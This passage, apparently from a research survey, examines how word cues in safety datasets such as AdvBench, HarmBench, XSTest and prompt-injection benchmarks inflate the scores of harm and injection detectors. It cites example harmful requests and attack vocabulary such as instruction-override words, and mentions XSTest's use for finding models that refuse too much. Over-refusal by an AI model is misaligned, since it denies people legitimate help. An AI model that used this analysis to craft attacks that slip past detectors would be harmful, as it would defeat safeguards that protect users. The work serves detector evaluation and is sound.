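Red-team prompts also tend to state the harm openly. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) pooled HarmBench with the 520 prompts in AdvBench and plotted the 40 most frequent single words, word pairs and triples. Words such as "steal" and "commit" were prominent, both alone and in phrases such as "steal sensitive information", "steal confidential information", "commit identity theft" and "commit insider trading". Some frequent phrases, most clearly "without getting caught", sound incriminating even though each word is innocent on its own.

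Other frequent expressions, such as "tutorial" and "step-by-step instructions", describe the form of the answer and would be just as natural in a request for help building a bookshelf. Whether they predict harm depends on how often the harmless prompts in the same dataset also use them.

Golchin and Wetter argue that real attackers seldom use such blunt language because it easily triggers safety mechanisms. If they are right, these words have a real connection with harm but are much more common in the benchmarks than in actual attacks. Their analysis covers only harmful prompts, though, so it does not measure how well any word separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. "Steal" would probably be a strong cue if the harmless prompts came from Alpaca, but it might not be a cue at all if they were questions about preventing theft.

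The repeated phrases also make the prompts resemble each other. Golchin and Wetter computed the similarity of every pair of prompts within each safety dataset, and called a prompt unique if its similarity to every other prompt was below a chosen threshold. For comparison, they did the same with subsets of GSM8K, a set of maths problems, matched in size to the two safety datasets.

| Dataset | Unique prompts at a threshold of 0.85 | Threshold needed for 85% to be unique |
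|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | about 11% | 0.99 |
| GSM8K subset of the same size | nearly 94% | 0.85 |
| HarmBench | 84% | 0.90 |
| GSM8K subset of the same size | 96.5% | 0.80 |

More than 45% of the AdvBench prompts still had a match at a similarity threshold of 0.95, which Golchin and Wetter describe as near-identical. More than 11% had a match at 0.99, where the prompts are almost exact copies.

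AdvBench is clearly repetitive. The evidence that HarmBench is repetitive is weaker, since at 0.85 it falls only one percentage point short of the 85% that Golchin and Wetter consider a reasonable target. Part of the gap between AdvBench and GSM8K may be due to length, because maths problems several sentences long have more room to differ from each other than one-line requests. AdvBench also has so many near-copies that it may have supplied most of the frequent phrases in the pooled word counts, which Golchin and Wetter attribute to both datasets.

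These phrases can spread to other datasets because researchers have used AdvBench and HarmBench as seed data for newer benchmarks. Golchin and Wetter count more than 5,700 papers that cite the two datasets or their main derivatives, including JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT. A newer test set may therefore share wording with a classifier's training data, in which case a classifier that learned the old phrases will appear to generalise.

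### Posts collected by keyword

Abuse is rare in a random sample of social media posts, so researchers who need thousands of abusive examples often search for posts containing words that are likely to appear in abuse. In 2019, Wiegand and colleagues drew attention to the resulting bias in abusive-language datasets.

Suppose researchers search for "referee" after a bad-tempered football match, and annotators find abuse in 400 of the 1,000 results. For variety, the researchers add 1,000 random posts, of which 20 are abusive and none mentions a referee. "Referee" now occurs in 400 of the 420 abusive posts (95%) but in only 600 of the 1,580 others (38%), so a classifier using only that word has an AUROC of 0.79. This can happen even if the annotators labelled every post correctly, because the researchers searched on a day when people were angry with a referee. In an ordinary week, a much smaller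 share of the posts about referees would be abusive.

Leaving out the random posts would remove this cue, because "referee" would then occur in every text and predict nothing. But every post in the dataset would then be about one match, and other words would become cues. For example, if people who insulted the referee tended to use his surname, while people who defended him wrote about the rules, the surname would predict abuse.

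Collecting texts by keyword search can also make the task look easier than it is. The search misses abuse that doesn't contain the search terms, so the training and test sets include little of it.

### Stock words from language models

When a developer asks a language model for a low-stakes message, the instruction reveals the label, and the model tends to express that label in similar ways each time. GPT-4o's low-stakes messages, for example, use the words "minor" and "whiskers". The crowd workers who wrote SNLI also had habits when they knew the label, but they were many different people, while a dataset from one model and one instruction is more like the work of a single author.

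These habits are hard to suppress even when developers monitor them. Wu and Wei had Claude write about 520,000 pairs of harmful and harmless requests while a program tracked words that kept appearing mostly in the harmful or mostly in the harmless requests. When the writing ended, pairs with "never" only in the harmful request still outnumbered pairs with it only in the harmless one by 13,896. For "own", pairs with the word only in the harmless request were more common, by 14,815. For each word, the share of requests containing it differed between the classes by just under 3 percentage points, so a classifier using that word alone would have an AUROC of about 0.51.

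A word-only classifier can combine many cues this weak into a much stronger signal. If 50 words each occur in 8% of harmful texts and 5% of harmless ones, independently of each other, any one of them alone gives an AUROC of 0.515. A classifier that counts how many of the 50 a text contains reaches about 0.73, and with 200 such words it would reach about 0.89. Real words carry overlapping information, so the combined AUROC is usually lower than this calculation suggests. Still, a dataset can have a high word-only score even if no single word is as conspicuous as "whiskers".

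Model-written answers can also introduce stock words. Some datasets label a model's response instead of the user's prompt, and developers may add safe examples by having a model generate refusals. Wu and Wei derived roughly 256,000 rows from the moderation dataset Aegis 2.0, and about a quarter of them were based on synthetic refusals. Language models tend to phrase refusals alike, so in a dataset where most of the safe answers are refusals, "sorry" and "can't" would predict safety. A classifier that relied on these words would misclassify a safe answer that helps with a harmless request, and an answer that apologises and then gives dangerous instructions.

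### An audit of 26 public datasets

These routes can combine in the same dataset, so we also need to know how well all the words together predict the label. Wu and Wei ran their word-only check on 26 public datasets, on subjects including toxicity, jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training), prompt injection, deception and sycophancy. They obtained a usable score for 14 datasets, with AUROCs between 0.70 and 1.00.

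The 12 missing datasets affect how far this result generalises. Keeping whole conversations or templates together can make it hard to get both labels into every fold, especially when there are few groups. Suppose a dataset consists of ten conversations, five entirely harmful and five entirely harmless, and a program randomly assigns two to each of five folds. Every fold gets one of each kind only about one time in eight. Otherwise, at least one fold has a single label and the dataset is excluded.

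Datasets in which every conversation or template has only one label are especially likely to fail in this way, and in those datasets anything that identifies the template also reveals the label. The audit may therefore have left out some of the worst cases. But a dataset can also fail because it has too few groups, which doesn't necessarily make its vocabulary differ between labels, so there is no reliable way to guess what the 12 omitted datasets would have scored.

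A probe also scored well on the 14 datasets. Wu and Wei trained it on activations from every layer of Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters. With only 32 labelled training texts, the probe scored 0.90 or more on seven of the datasets. With far more training texts, up to 31,623 on the largest datasets, its scores ranged from 0.898 to 1.000. The probe could have learned this quickly because the vocabulary of the texts reveals their labels, or because the language model already represents the distinction between the classes clearly in its activations.

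Wu and Wei conclude that a bag of words alone separates the labels of each dataset they could score. That is accurate for an AUROC of 1.00 but overstates the result for 0.70. The next table converts AUROC into quantities that are easier to interpret, assuming the classifier's scores follow a bell curve of the same width in each class.

| Word-only AUROC | Best accuracy with equal classes | Positives caught at a false positive rate of 1% |
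|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 64% | 6% |
| 0.80 | 72% | 13% |
| 0.90 | 82% | 30% |
| 0.95 | 88% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 83% |
| 1.00 | 100% | 100% |

A word-only classifier that scores 0.70 would be nearly useless as a filter, because at a false positive rate of 1% it would miss 94% of harmful texts. The dataset can still serve as a test, because a detector that scores 0.95 on it is probably using information that the word counts did not provide. That information might be meaning, but it might also be formatting or some other accident of how people made the dataset.

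When a bag-of-words classifier scores 1.00 on a dataset, no detector can score higher, so the dataset can't show whether a detector is better than word counts. It is also a poor choice for training, because a probe or guard model can learn the list of words without being penalised.

The scores in between are hard to compare because the datasets differ in size and in what counts as a group. A classifier trained on a few hundred texts may miss cues that it would find in tens of thousands. Holding out whole templates is a more demanding test than holding out conversations that all share one style. A dataset that scores 0.80 could therefore have stronger word cues than one that scores 0.85.

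### Whether the same words work on other datasets

Wu and Wei trained and tested their word-only classifiers within each dataset. Akinrele and Gowda trained their prompt-injection baseline on one pool of prompts, then tested it on held-out prompts from the same pool and on three test sets from other sources. The scores in the next table are averages over their three random splits of the pool.

| Test set | Word-only AUROC | Attacks caught at a false positive rate of 1% |
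|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts from the training pool (AdvBench, JailbreakBench and Deepset) | 0.896 | 28% |
| Harmful prompts from HarmBench, benign prompts from Alpaca | 0.673 | 11% |
| Attacks from the r1char9 dataset, benign prompts from NotInject | 0.923 | 23% |
| Qualifire prompt-injection benchmark | 0.743 | 4% |

The score of 0.896 may be partly due to near-duplicate prompts. Akinrele and Gowda removed duplicates after standardising characters and spacing, which would catch identical prompts but not the reworded ones common in AdvBench.

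The fall to 0.673 on HarmBench and Alpaca shows that much of what the classifier learned about words did not transfer. Words could still be informative there, since a classifier trained on part of that test set could learn the differences between HarmBench and Alpaca directly and would probably score much higher. The low figure is still a little surprising because Golchin and Wetter report overt language in both AdvBench and HarmBench. The training pool had only 694 prompts, so its vocabulary may have lacked many of HarmBench's words. The training pool's benign prompts may also have had little in common with Alpaca's.

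The highest score in the table is on NotInject, which should have been the hardest test set. It consists of benign prompts containing words typical of attacks, such as "ignore" and "system", and is meant to expose detectors that flag anything with those words. Yet the word-only classifier did better on it than on held-out prompts from its own training pool. Akinrele and Gowda attribute this to the attacks' explicit vocabulary for overriding instructions, which is easy to separate from benign text.

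Another of their results makes this explanation doubtful. Adding features that flag overt attack language, including attempts to override instructions and mentions of system prompts, raised the classifier's AUROC from 0.896 to 0.920 on the training pool but cut it from 0.923 to 0.778 on the test set with NotInject. If override vocabulary separated the attacks from the benign prompts, the flags should have helped. It seems more likely that the original classifier relied on other words that differed between the two halves, which came from separate datasets. Matching the most alarming words is therefore not enough to make two sources alike.

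The last column also shows why AUROC alone can mislead. On Qualifire, the classifier ranked attacks above benign prompts about three times in four, but it caught only 4% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate. The conversion table is only a rough guide at very low false positive rates. Its bell-curve calculation predicts about 8% for Qualifire, and 38% for the test set with NotInject, where Akinrele and Gowda measured 23%. For HarmBench and Alpaca, it predicts less than half of the actual 11%.

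The XSTest and OR-Bench datasets both include harmless prompts that sound dangerous. In XSTest, alarming words appear in both safe and unsafe prompts, so these words alone are a poor guide to the labels. Even so, in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), a text classifier trained on XSTest reached an AUROC of 0.640 on OR-Bench, which other authors wrote by a different method. It scored higher on XSTest itself. The classifier had evidently learned something from the text that was modestly useful on OR-Bench.

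## What the cues do to detectors and to their test scores

A word cue gives a detector an easy way to predict a dataset's labels, but only tests on edited texts or on data collected differently can show whether the detector uses it. Edited texts are often unnatural. New data are more realistic, but they differ from the training data in topic, length and style as well as vocabulary, so a lower score can have several causes.

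### Probes on unseen datasets

Wang and colleagues tried both approaches on the same kind of probe. They trained a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the widest gap between two classes, on a language model's last-layer activations at each prompt's last token. Each training set combined one harmful dataset with one harmless one, using at most 500 prompts from each. They held out a fifth of the prompts for testing, and the probes consistently scored above 98% on them. A naive Bayes classifier trained on counts of words and short word sequences scored between 84% and 100%, and usually above 95%.

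For the harder test, they trained probes on one harmless dataset (Alpaca) and one of two harmful datasets (BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions). They then ran the probes on one harmless dataset (Dolly) and two harmful ones (HarmBench and AdvBench), none of which were used in training. The next table shows the share of prompts the probes flagged as harmful, for three of the seven language models.

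| Language model | Harmful training data | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | BeaverTailsEval | 15.4% | 29.5% | 34.2% |
| Gemma-3-4b | ForbiddenQuestions | 9.4% | 7.5% | 11.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 14.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.8% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BeaverTailsEval | 14.4% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
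| Llama-3.1-70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

A misplaced threshold alone can't explain all the low figures for HarmBench and AdvBench, because several probes flagged a larger share of harmless prompts than of harmful ones. If all the scores had shifted down together, a probe that still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones would have flagged even fewer of the harmless ones. The Llama-3.1-70B probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged 5.4% of Dolly's harmless prompts and 0.4% of AdvBench's harmful ones. Six of the seven probes trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged a smaller share of HarmBench than of Dolly.

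Sentence form may explain part of this. BeaverTailsEval and ForbiddenQuestions consist largely of questions, while Alpaca contains mostly instructions, so a probe can separate them by learning that questions are harmful. Such a probe would classify AdvBench's prompts as harmless, because they are instructions. Wang and colleagues' results from early layers fit this explanation. At the first layer, the activation of the last token still mostly reflects that token and a rough mixture of those before it, yet probes trained there classified 94% to 98% of held-out prompts correctly. This accuracy would be less surprising if a question mark at the end of a prompt were nearly enough than if the task required understanding harm. Form cannot be the whole explanation, because Dolly also contains many questions, and every probe classified at least 79% of Dolly's prompts as harmless.

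A larger language model did not help, as the rows for the two Llama models show. Probes on middle layers flagged 32% to 46% of AdvBench, about the same as probes on the last layer. Results were similar for the base versions of the models, which were not trained to follow instructions or refuse harmful ones. The weakness therefore seems to come from the training data and how the probe reads the activations, not from the choice of model or layer.

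### Harmless requests in the form of harmful ones

Wang and colleagues next edited the prompts. They asked GPT-4o to replace harmful terms with harmless ones while keeping the grammar and length the same, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They trained probes on the original harmful prompts, with Alpaca or Dolly as the harmless examples, and tested them on the rewrites, which a harm detector should classify as harmless. They then had GPT-4o paraphrase the rewrites into different sentence forms and tested the probes again. The next table shows the accuracy of the probes trained with Alpaca.

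| Language model | Dataset | Original prompts | Harmless rewrites | Paraphrased rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | AdvBench | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma-3-4b | HarmBench | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

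The Gemma probe's 24.4% accuracy on the rewrites means it flagged about three in four harmless prompts. Accuracy was between 8% and 37% across all the datasets that Wang and colleagues rewrote. Replacing the support vector machine with logistic regression or a small neural network made little difference.

This is strong evidence that the probes did not recognise harm, but it also counts against the simplest keyword explanation. GPT-4o had replaced "bomb" and words like it, yet most of the flags remained. The probes must have responded largely to what was left, such as the "How to make" construction. GPT-4o may also have left some incriminating words in place, and a probe might treat odd phrases like "make a bread" unpredictably. Even so, the test suggests that the probes relied more on sentence form than on alarming vocabulary.

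A word-only classifier can pick up a good deal of sentence form from common words, because a bag of words contains "how", "to" and "make" as well as "bomb". This helps explain why naive Bayes did so well on the original datasets. It is also another reason to keep stop words in an audit, since a list of suspicious nouns and verbs would have missed the cue that mattered most here.

The recovery after paraphrasing confirms that phrasing caused the false alarms, but it does not show that the probes could recognise a harmless request without the misleading phrasing. A probe that classifies anything in an unfamiliar form as harmless would also do well on the paraphrases, and many probes of the type tested had done this with harmful prompts from unseen datasets.

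Wang and colleagues also asked three of the language models whether prompts were safe. The models classified at least 99.8% of Alpaca and Dolly correctly, and between 96.5% and 99.8% of AdvBench and HarmBench. The researchers conclude that the models understand harm and that the probes fail to extract this understanding. The models clearly did better than the probes on unseen datasets, since they needed no training on any of them. But this comparison used only the original prompts, in which overt language makes the answer easy. A fairer test of understanding would also give the prompted models the harmless rewrites.

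### False alarms on alarming words

XSTest is better suited to testing whether detectors rely on vocabulary, because it includes safe prompts such as "How to kill a Python process". Röttger and colleagues designed it in 2023 to find language models that refuse too much, but it works equally well for detectors. Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts.

They take this as evidence that the probes depend on trigger words as well as sentence form. That is probably right, but the false positive rate alone can't separate the two effects, because "How to kill a Python process" both contains a trigger word and has the same form as many harmful prompts. Comparing it with "How to start a Python process" would isolate the effect of "kill". McKenzie and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they deleted "emergency" from a message, but only on a few handwritten examples.

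Specialists can use alarming words routinely in their work. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) studies streaming probes, which update their score with each token during a conversation, for detecting attempts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It reports that such probes often flag harmless expert discussions because the discussions contain the same terms as harmful requests. The false alarms persisted even though earlier developers had included many harmless texts from these fields in the training data.

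He and colleagues trace part of the problem to how the probes combine scores. Many streaming probes average the scores of the latest 16 tokens to get a window score, then train on a weighted average of all the window scores, with much more weight on the high ones. Suppose a harmless conversation has 100 windows, of which 99 score −3 and one, containing the name of a pathogen, scores +4. With softmax, a common choice that makes each window's weight proportional to the exponential of its score, the high-scoring window gets 92% of the weight. The combined score is 3.4, which a logistic function converts to a 97% probability of harm. A plain average would be −2.9, which converts to about 5%.

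He and colleagues instead average the eight highest window scores during training. In the example, this gives −2.1, or an 11% probability. Consecutive windows share 15 of their 16 tokens, so one very strong token can still raise all eight scores. They also penalize uneven scores within harmless conversations, which discourages isolated peaks. With both changes, the share of harmful conversations caught at a 1% false positive rate rose by 35.55% relative to strong streaming baselines.

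The effect of the averaging rule alone is less certain. On chemistry conversations with Llama-3.1-8B, it raised a version of AUROC that emphasises low false positive rates from 78.9% to 81.0%, but the new score had a standard deviation of 2.8 points across runs. Performance also still deteriorates in long professional conversations dense with technical terms, as He and colleagues acknowledge. Many windows in such conversations score highly, so averaging more of them does not help.

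The name of a pathogen has a real connection with harm, unlike "whiskers" in a dataset of low-stakes messages. Someone seeking a biological weapon is much more likely than a random user to mention a pathogen, but so is a biologist, and the word alone doesn't distinguish the two. A detector that treats the topic as sufficient evidence of intent can still flag biologists after a developer has removed every cue that data collection introduced by accident.

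### Removing the most predictive words

*The Illusion of Intent*, a paper on the website of the machine learning conference ICML 2026, tests the role of vocabulary in linear probes that detect malicious intent. These probes often get near-perfect scores, even across datasets. Removing highly predictive words lowered their AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10 on several language models.

The near-perfect scores across datasets suggest that testing a detector on an outside dataset does not always reveal its reliance on word cues, perhaps because newer datasets often draw on AdvBench and HarmBench.

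A probe with no useful information would have an AUROC of about 0.5. An AUROC below 0.10 means the ranking is almost completely reversed, and changing the sign of every score would raise it above 0.90. The edited texts therefore still contained information that separated the classes, but the probes associated it with the wrong class.

A reversal like this can happen if the other parts of malicious prompts were already lowering the score. For example, the alarming words in a typical malicious prompt might add 6 to a probe's score while the rest of the prompt subtracts 2, for a total of 4. If a typical benign prompt scores −1, the probe already ranks the two correctly, so training need not correct the −2. Without the alarming words, the malicious prompt scores −2 and ranks below the benign one. The reversal could also happen if removing words leaves malicious prompts shorter or more broken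 than benign ones, and the probe associates such text with the benign class.

The result shows a fault in the probes only if the ablation left enough evidence to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. If it removes "steal" from "how do I steal a car", no reader can tell that the request was harmful, because the word was the evidence as well as a possible lexical cue. People or a strong language model could test this by classifying the same edited prompts. If they still can, the probes were relying on words that a better detector would not need. Otherwise, the ablation destroyed the distinction that the labels were supposed to record. Removing an equal number of randomly chosen words would also help show how much damage comes from broken sentences alone.

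Losing all the evidence would lower the score only to 0.5, so the reversal does suggest that the probes had learned something odd. A second test in the paper avoids the problem by using benign and malicious prompts that share vocabulary but differ in intent. Standard probes showed further weaknesses on this test, and the paper proposes contrastive training on pairs as a remedy. The subtitle's description of the probes as "sophisticated keyword counters" fits the evidence for these probes but is too strong for probes in general.

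### Leaving out one dataset at a time

The result of a test on a single unseen dataset depends heavily on which dataset the experimenter picks. Leave-one-dataset-out testing, which Fomin used, avoids this choice by leaving out each dataset in turn. The idea comes from research on domain generalisation, which tries to make classifiers work on kinds of data they did not see in training. Leave-one-dataset-out testing requires one training run per dataset. Each run takes minutes for a probe but can require a great deal of compute for a guard model, which is one reason so much of the evidence concerns probes.

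Fomin found that pooled AUROC fell from 0.997 to 0.912, but results differed greatly between datasets. Six datasets came with their own test sets, so Fomin could compare a probe's accuracy with and without training data from the same source.

| Dataset | Accuracy with the source in training | Accuracy with the source left out |
|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% |
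| Qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| Safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The two columns use different samples from each dataset, so small differences mean little, but the first four rows show a serious problem. Enron contains only harmless emails, yet the probe flagged 17.4% of them when trained without any Enron data, compared with 0.8% when trained on other Enron emails. Some of the remaining datasets contain attacks hidden in emails, so the probe trained without Enron may have learned to associate emails with attacks instead of with harmless text.

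Part of the fall in pooled AUROC to 0.912 could reflect differences in scale between probes. A dataset with only one label has no AUROC of its own, so Fomin combined the scores from all the left-out datasets before computing it. Those scores came from 17 probes, one for each dataset after Fomin merged two that shared a design. If one probe tends to give higher scores than another, a harmless prompt scored by the first can outrank a harmful prompt scored by the second, even if each probe ranks its own prompts well. Mismatched scales would not explain the losses in accuracy within single datasets, though a badly placed threshold could account for some of them.

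To find out how much the probes relied on shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's activations as a long list of features. Most features are zero for any given text, and ideally each one tracks a single recognisable concept. Fomin trained a classifier on the features from all the datasets, then trained it again with each dataset left out. The retention of feature j is

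$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

where w_j is the feature's weight in the full classifier and the numerator is its weight with dataset i left out. If a weight of 2.0 drops to 0.5 when one particular dataset is missing and changes less in every other case, the retention is 0.25. Such a feature owes most of its apparent value to one dataset, and Fomin counts it as a shortcut if its retention falls below a threshold.

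With a threshold of 0.5, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features (28%) were shortcuts. The share was 14% at 0.3 and 56% at 0.7, so it depends largely on the choice of threshold, which the data don't determine. It also varied with the language model, reaching 44% for Gemma-3-27B at a threshold of 0.5.

Six of the 14 shortcuts were active at least one and a half times as often on malicious prompts as on benign ones, so a simple comparison of frequencies would have classed them as good signs of malice. They lost their value only when a particular dataset was missing. Similarly, a word may be frequent in the malicious half of a pooled collection because it appears constantly in one large dataset, which a comparison within each dataset would show. However, not all of Fomin's features are words; some are things like the formatting of emails and code.

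Removing the 14 shortcuts changed the pooled AUROC by only 0.1 percentage points because other features made up for them, so Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts caused the gap. Fomin also removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified a prompt's source. If the probes had used source information only as a substitute for signs of malice, this should have improved their results on left-out datasets. Instead, the average fell by 1.75 percentage points, while removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. Results improved by 21.4 points on one dataset and fell by 34.4 on another. Information about a prompt's source apparently overlaps in the activations with information about whether it is malicious, so an experimenter cannot simply remove the source information.

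### A case where probes beat word counts

The high-stakes probes of McKenzie and colleagues are the best evidence that a probe can learn more than a list of words. A bag-of-words classifier predicted the labels of their synthetic training messages with 88.9% accuracy, so a probe could have scored well on those messages by learning words alone. They compared the best of several word-only classifiers, a support vector machine on TF-IDF values, with an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token's activations. They tested both on six datasets from other sources, including medical reports, conversations involving tools, and social media posts about mental health. The probe averaged an AUROC of 0.916 and far outperformed the word-only classifier.

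These datasets differed greatly from the training messages. Their average text length ranged from 23 to 804 tokens, compared with 99 for the synthetic messages. Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one token distribution differs from another, was between 0.82 and 2.50 for the outside datasets but 0.02 for held-out synthetic messages. A detector that had learned only GPT-4o's stock words would have found few of them in these datasets.

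The comparison does not rule out a subtler word-based rule. Training a word-only classifier on "crisis" gives it no information about "haemorrhage", whereas a probe receives activations from a language model that represents the two words as related. The probe could therefore outperform TF-IDF by responding to words with alarming meanings while largely ignoring context. McKenzie and colleagues also trained probes on messages in one language and tested them on others, among English, French, German and Hindi, and found no significant effect on accuracy. A rule based on alarming concepts could transfer between languages in this way, although a list of English words could not. The false alarm over "emergency exit doors" seems to come from such a concept-based rule.

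The labels may also inflate the probe's scores. GPT-4o wrote the training messages and labelled both the training and the outside data. If it tends to rate a text as high-stakes when it contains certain expressions, the probe could learn this tendency and score higher on every dataset. McKenzie and colleagues checked 20 texts from each outside dataset by hand and agreed with GPT-4o about 87% of the time, which makes a serious distortion less likely. They also dropped texts with intermediate ratings, which makes the task easier for any detector.

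Three differences may explain why these probes held up so well when those of Wang and colleagues collapsed. First, McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o write both classes of training data, in paired situations with matching tones, languages and formats, and removed some of the texts with the strongest confounding words. Wang and colleagues took the two classes from unrelated datasets, so any feature that identified the source also identified the label. Second, McKenzie and colleagues' best probes used every token, and their last-token probe consistently did poorly on outside data. Third, AUROC is a more lenient measure than accuracy at a fixed threshold. The high-stakes probes tended to underestimate the stakes on the outside datasets, which lowers accuracy but need not change the ranking that AUROC measures.

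The results are compatible, and they suggest that a probe relies on superficial cues mainly when those cues are nearly enough to predict the labels in the training data. Identifying which difference mattered most would require training both kinds of probe on both kinds of data.

### What a misleading test does to comparisons

A short calculation shows how a cue can inflate one detector's score and put it ahead of a better one. Suppose a cue gives away the label of 80% of the texts in a test set. Detector A uses the cue and gets all of those texts right, along with 70% of the others. Its accuracy is

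$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.7 = 0.94$$

Detector B ignores the cue and classifies 90% of texts correctly whether or not the cue is present. Detector A relies on the cue and scores 94% on the test, but in use, where the cue is absent, it would be right only 70% of the time. It would do even worse on texts where the cue pointed to the wrong label.

Fomin's results show such a reversal. The next table gives the AUROC of probes on four language models, first in ordinary cross-validation and then with whole datasets left out.

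| Language model | Cross-validation | Dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |

The Llama probe did worst in cross-validation, with twice the error of the smaller Qwen model's probe (0.004 against 0.002). When whole datasets were left out of training, the Llama probe was a close second, and the smaller Qwen model's probe had nearly twice its error (0.171 against 0.088). Results on individual datasets could be even harder to predict from cross-validation. The Llama probe detected 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a dataset of instructions hidden in the output of tools, while the smaller Qwen model's probe detected none.

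Inflated test scores can also lead a developer to choose the wrong kind of detector. A probe with an AUROC of 0.997 on held-out prompts would appear to make a separate guard model unnecessary. When Fomin excluded each test prompt's source from the training data, the Llama probe caught 69.7% of plain harmful requests and flagged 6.8% of benign prompts. LlamaGuard caught 97.4% of the same requests at a false positive rate of 3.0%. On jailbreaks, the probe caught 71.2% and LlamaGuard 28.9%. The comparison slightly favours LlamaGuard, whose training data may have included similar requests, but its better results on plain requests would still matter to a developer screening ordinary chat.

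Differences between detectors also disappear when a dataset is too easy. On the 14 public datasets with usable word-only scores, Wu and Wei's probe already had a median AUROC of 0.90 after 32 labels. A developer who used these datasets to test whether more labels or a larger language model would improve the probe would see little gain and might stop too early.

Results are very different on Wu and Wei's own dataset of true and false factual statements, where the statements in each pair differ only in the name or value that decides the truth. The formula fitted to their results predicts an AUROC of about 0.51 for the same kind of probe after 32 labels, barely above chance. With a million labels, scores ranged from 0.82 for a language model with 0.5 billion parameters to 0.94 for one with 72 billion, a clear benefit from the larger model. The comparison with public datasets is not exact, since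 judging facts requires knowledge that spotting a threat does not, and some public datasets may be easy for legitimate reasons. But when word counts alone also score well on a dataset, word cues are the obvious explanation to suspect.

False alarms are easy to overlook because they can fall on a small group. Imagine that 2% of the harmless messages to a service are about biology, and that a probe flags 30% of those but only 0.4% of the rest. Its overall false positive rate is

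$$0.02 \times 0.30 + 0.98 \times 0.004 \approx 0.01$$

or 1%, which looks acceptable. Yet about 60% of the false alarms fall on the biology messages, and a biologist who sends ten of them should expect three flags. If the harmless half of the test set came from general chat, with hardly any biology in it, the measured rate would be close to 0.4% and the problem would not show up at all. He and colleagues drew 11,000 harmless conversations for one of their tests from WildChat, a collection of general chat, but they also tested on biology conversations and on harmless prompts that contained several biological terms.

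## Deciding which predictive words are confounders

A ranked list shows which words predict the label, but not which of them are confounders. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, trained a word-only classifier on film reviews and found that "seagal", the surname of an action star, had a larger weight than "failure". They had two annotators judge whether the most predictive words in four datasets were genuine or spurious. In the two datasets on toxicity, the annotators called 112 of 230 words spurious. They agreed on 96% of words overall, so the judgment is evidently easy for many words.

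In harder cases, whether a word is a confounder depends on what "spurious" means, and researchers use at least three criteria. Six words illustrate where the criteria differ: "whiskers", "minor", "crisis" and "emergency" in messages labelled by their stakes, and a racial slur and the name of an ethnic group in posts labelled as hateful or not.

### Competency, causation and deployment

The strictest criterion is the assumption behind the z-statistic, that no single word should predict the label. Gardner and colleagues call a task that meets this criterion a competency problem, and give the example of "amazing" in film reviews. The word usually accompanies praise, but it can also appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, so a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone. By this criterion, all six words, including the slur, are spurious in any dataset where they predict the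 label.

Gardner and colleagues also found that slight imbalances affect models. They gave single words to ALBERT, a small language model trained on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z-statistics to the 50 with the lowest. The model's probability for the label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher on average for the high-z words, although isolated words are an unnatural input.

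The competency criterion is easy to apply because it needs only counts, but datasets can almost never satisfy it. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) illustrates this with a toy grammar of restaurant reviews. Neither the verb nor the adjective would predict the sentiment only if half of the positive reviews took a form like "wasn't disappointing" and half of the negative ones took a form like "wasn't great". Similarly, each slur in a hate-speech dataset would have to appear in as many harmless posts as hateful ones.

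Eisenstein compares this with a causal criterion. A word is spurious in the causal sense if it predicts the label but changing it would not change the true label, the one a careful reader would give the edited text. Suppose "pizza" predicts positive reviews because the reviewers like pizza, and "amazing" predicts them too. In "the pizza was amazing", changing "pizza" to "movie" leaves the review positive, but changing "amazing" to "greasy" makes it negative, so only "pizza" is spurious. "Whiskers" is also spurious because replacing it with "tail" does not change the stakes.

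For a detector in use, it may matter more whether the correlation holds there. Gardner and colleagues concede that relying on "amazing" is useful if the goal is simply to classify reviews accurately. By this deployment criterion, a word is legitimate evidence if it is still more common in one class than the other in the texts that the detector will see. In the running example, "crisis" occurs in 25% of high-stakes messages and 5% of low-stakes ones, a ratio of 5. If those rates held in a service where 1% of messages are high-stakes, the probability that a message containing "crisis" is high-stakes would be

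$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.25}{0.01 \times 0.25 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 0.05$$

This is far below the 25 out of 30 in the dataset but about five times the base rate, so the word is useful. If the rates in real traffic were 4% and 2%, the ratio would be only 2. "Crisis" would then be partly a legitimate cue and partly a confounder, and a detector trained on the dataset would give it too much weight.

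The next table applies the causal and deployment criteria to the six words.

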